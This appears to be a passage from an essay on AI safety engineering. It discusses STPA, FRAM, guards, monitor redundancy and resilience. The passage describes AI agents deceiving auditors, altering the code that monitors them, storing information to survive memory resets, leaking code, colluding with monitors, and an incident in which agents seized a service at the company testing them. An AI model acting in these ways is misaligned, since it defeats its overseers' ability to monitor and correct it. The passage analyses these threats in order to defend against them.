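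Even if the auditors are right, the case suggests that STPA is hard to learn without help. It may go quickly with help, since Thomas and Young report that the US Air Force took one to two weeks to apply it before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. A regulator that wants developers to use STPA should ask to see the work, because a developer could fill a report with "unsafe control actions" without having done the analysis.

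### An agent that can act on its controllers

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent might persuade the person reviewing its work to overlook problems, change the code that monitors it, or help produce propaganda and lobbying that weaken the laws that govern it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents took control of a service inside the company that was testing them. Automating research could also weaken oversight even if the AI does not misbehave, because it leaves fewer people who might object to a bad decision or report it. People could lose control through a series of such changes, each making the next one easier.

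This makes AI safety partly a security problem, and gaps in an analysis matter much more when something is looking for them. Suppose analysts have blocked 95 of 100 equally likely routes to a loss. An accident that follows a route at random has a 5% chance of getting through, but an agent that can try all the routes will find one of the five left open.

Leveson replies that STPA already covers deliberate harm, because analysts look for every way a loss could occur, whether or not anyone intends it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* provides some support for this. It analyses an agent that may be trying to leak a company's code. In one scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor that malicious work is trustworthy. In another, the agent stores information in ordinary files so that the information survives when the company resets the agent's memory.

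An analyst can therefore represent an agent that works against its controllers, but it is much harder to know whether the list of the agent's possible actions is complete. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. Developers also need people to attack the safeguards, and an STPA can help those people decide where to start.

FRAM has more trouble with hostile behaviour because it assumes good faith. Carlucci and colleagues point out that none of their four FRAM patterns requires an agent with a strategy. That makes the patterns more believable for today's ordinary work, but a hostile agent could also exploit them, for example by misleading reviewers who tend to trust its explanations. It is therefore safest to treat the patterns as a minimum, since an agent working against its controllers could add others.

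### Can a weaker controller constrain a stronger system?

A controller needs a model of what it controls, but Barrett and colleagues argue that this doesn't rule out people controlling an AI that understands more than they do. They give the example of a chief executive, who constrains a company of thousands of people even though the company knows and can do far more than the executive. Safety engineers have used STPA to analyse such hierarchies.

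The comparison shows that a controller doesn't have to be more capable than what it controls, but it doesn't show that the same arrangements would work for AI. Employees have different interests, watch one another, can go to jail and work at about the same speed as their managers, all of which helps a chief executive control them. Thousands of copies of one model might share the same goals and act much faster. Barrett and colleagues mention some of these differences, including speed and the scale on which an AI could deceive people. They leave open whether their approach would work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task, or for more capable systems.

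A controller may need only a simple model if it enforces a simple limit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding AI with "guards", simpler systems that check or restrict what it does. A device can block all outgoing network connections without any model of why an agent tries to connect. Engineers can examine such a guard far more thoroughly than they can examine the AI model, so they can have strong confidence in the whole system while assuming little about the AI.

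Testing the AI alone could not provide that confidence. The most demanding safety-critical computer systems must typically fail less than once in a billion uses. To support such a claim under the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure, all under the same conditions.

Guards are harder to build when applying the limit takes intelligence. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, and a guard for a hospital's summaries has to notice that an allergy is missing. Both guards may need AI, in which case they need guards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding layers until the last one is simple enough to engineer conventionally. That seems realistic for limits on network access, but much less so for a limit such as "do not mislead the reviewer".

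There may be no control structure that works for a sufficiently advanced AI. Barrett and colleagues argue that the analysis would still be useful if designers learned this from it in time to decide not to build the system. But finding no gaps would not show that a control structure works, because the AI may be able to see gaps that the analysts cannot.

### The same flaw at several levels

AI systems increasingly act as controllers too. The company in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* runs one of its monitors on a second copy of the agent being monitored. The analysis assumes that this monitor might collude with the agent, and pairs it with a less capable model that the company trusts more.

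Even without collusion, a shared blind spot limits what extra monitors can achieve. Suppose that a share *s* of dangerous actions gets past every monitor because all of them have the same flaw, and that each of *k* monitors independently misses a share *m* of the rest:

**combined miss rate = s + (1 − s) × mᵏ**

If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1%. But if 2% of dangerous actions fall into a blind spot that all three share, together they miss about 2.1%, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring that below 2%.

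The blind spot could extend to the safety analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) presents a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. An ordinary program creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and a model fills it in. The program ensures that no combination is left out, whereas tired human analysts may miss some. But the model supplies the content, and a model that overlooks a danger when it writes code may also overlook it when it analyses that code.

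The tool can also have a model from another company vote on the results. This is a sensible precaution, though models trained on largely the same text may still share mistakes. A different kind of safeguard, such as a physical limit on network access, gives more independence than another language model.

STPA is fairly well suited to finding this sort of weakness. In the fertiliser study, the HAZOP did not adequately cover common causes that undermine supposedly independent protections. An analyst who labels every AI controller in the diagram with its underlying model could see at once which controllers might fail together.

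### Safe for what?

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes a more basic objection, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The paper responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Dobbe thinks treats safety too much as a matter of a model's outputs. If safety is a property of the whole system, as Leveson holds, nobody can establish that a model is safe without knowing how people will use it.

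Dobbe argues that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An accurate face recognition system can be dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a group. An unreliable weather forecast can be acceptable in aviation because crews get fresh measurements and know how to respond when the weather changes. Dobbe would prefer simpler, purpose-built models for many safety-critical jobs.

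The weather example also suggests that a safe system can include a general-purpose model, just as it can include an unreliable forecast, provided that analysts define the constraints for each deployment. A hospital can require complete information about allergies, and Utah can limit an AI to approved acne treatments. Internal deployment is also a particular use, so a developer can require that no agent in a test environment reaches the internet, whatever task the agent is doing.

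This answer works less well for a chatbot that people may ask about anything, or for published weights that anyone can build on. Dobbe is right that a developer cannot honestly call such a model safe without qualification. But some narrower claims hold in nearly every setting. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, even after further training, that danger depends little on who deploys the model. Such claims get harder to make as models become more capable, and Dobbe's objection is strongest for the most capable models.

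### An imagined combat drone

Salmon, Baber and colleagues tried to find the hazards of an AGI before one existed. They imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft run by AGI and applied two methods from human factors research, the study of how people and systems work together. In both methods, analysts map a system as a network, then ask what could go wrong if parts of it failed, such as the passing of a piece of information.

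The analysis produced five categories of risk: poor performance, goals that do not match people's, superintelligence, over-control, and enfeeblement, which usually means that people lose skills or authority because they rely on AI. The researchers expected existing defence procedures to handle most of the performance risks. They considered the risks from mismatched goals and superintelligence new to conventional safety management. They called for controls on the developers, inside the AGI and in the wider society.

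Over-control is especially relevant to anyone designing a control structure, because too much restriction can also be dangerous. For example, a drone that must wait for permission might fail to avoid a collision. STPA can include hazards of this kind, such as withdrawing a model from hospitals that have no substitute. A team that lists only the ways an AI might escape control will miss these hazards.

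The drone study shows that analysts can apply such methods to a system that does not exist, but not that they found the right risks, because there are no events to compare their list with. One of its two methods, EAST-BL, was also among those with weak to moderate results in the comparison that included STPA.

### Preparing to recover

If no analysis can find every hazard, it makes sense to put more effort into limiting damage and recovering from it. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took this position in November 2026, calling for more attention to societal resilience. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, institutions will have some time to adapt.

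Resilience measures can work even when no one has predicted exactly how an AI will fail. A hospital that can return to reading full records is protected against an AI summary that omits an allergy, a power cut and a developer's bankruptcy. An election office that lets voters correct a registration is protected against wrong dates from any chatbot. These measures also help with models whose weights are public.

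But a resilient institution still needs feedback. Hospital staff will not switch to the full records if nobody notices that the summaries are wrong. Resilience therefore moves some control from the developer to the people closer to the harm, who need information from the developer to exercise it.

Bloomfield and Rushby make resilience a major part of their approach to general-purpose AI because engineers cannot understand such models well enough to rule out faults in advance. They accept relying on resilience where some failures are tolerable and people can learn from them. They do not think it applies directly to irreversible or existential dangers, because people cannot learn from an accident they cannot recover from. For those dangers, they would use the same techniques to detect near misses early enough to impose controls before development or deployment reaches a critical stage.
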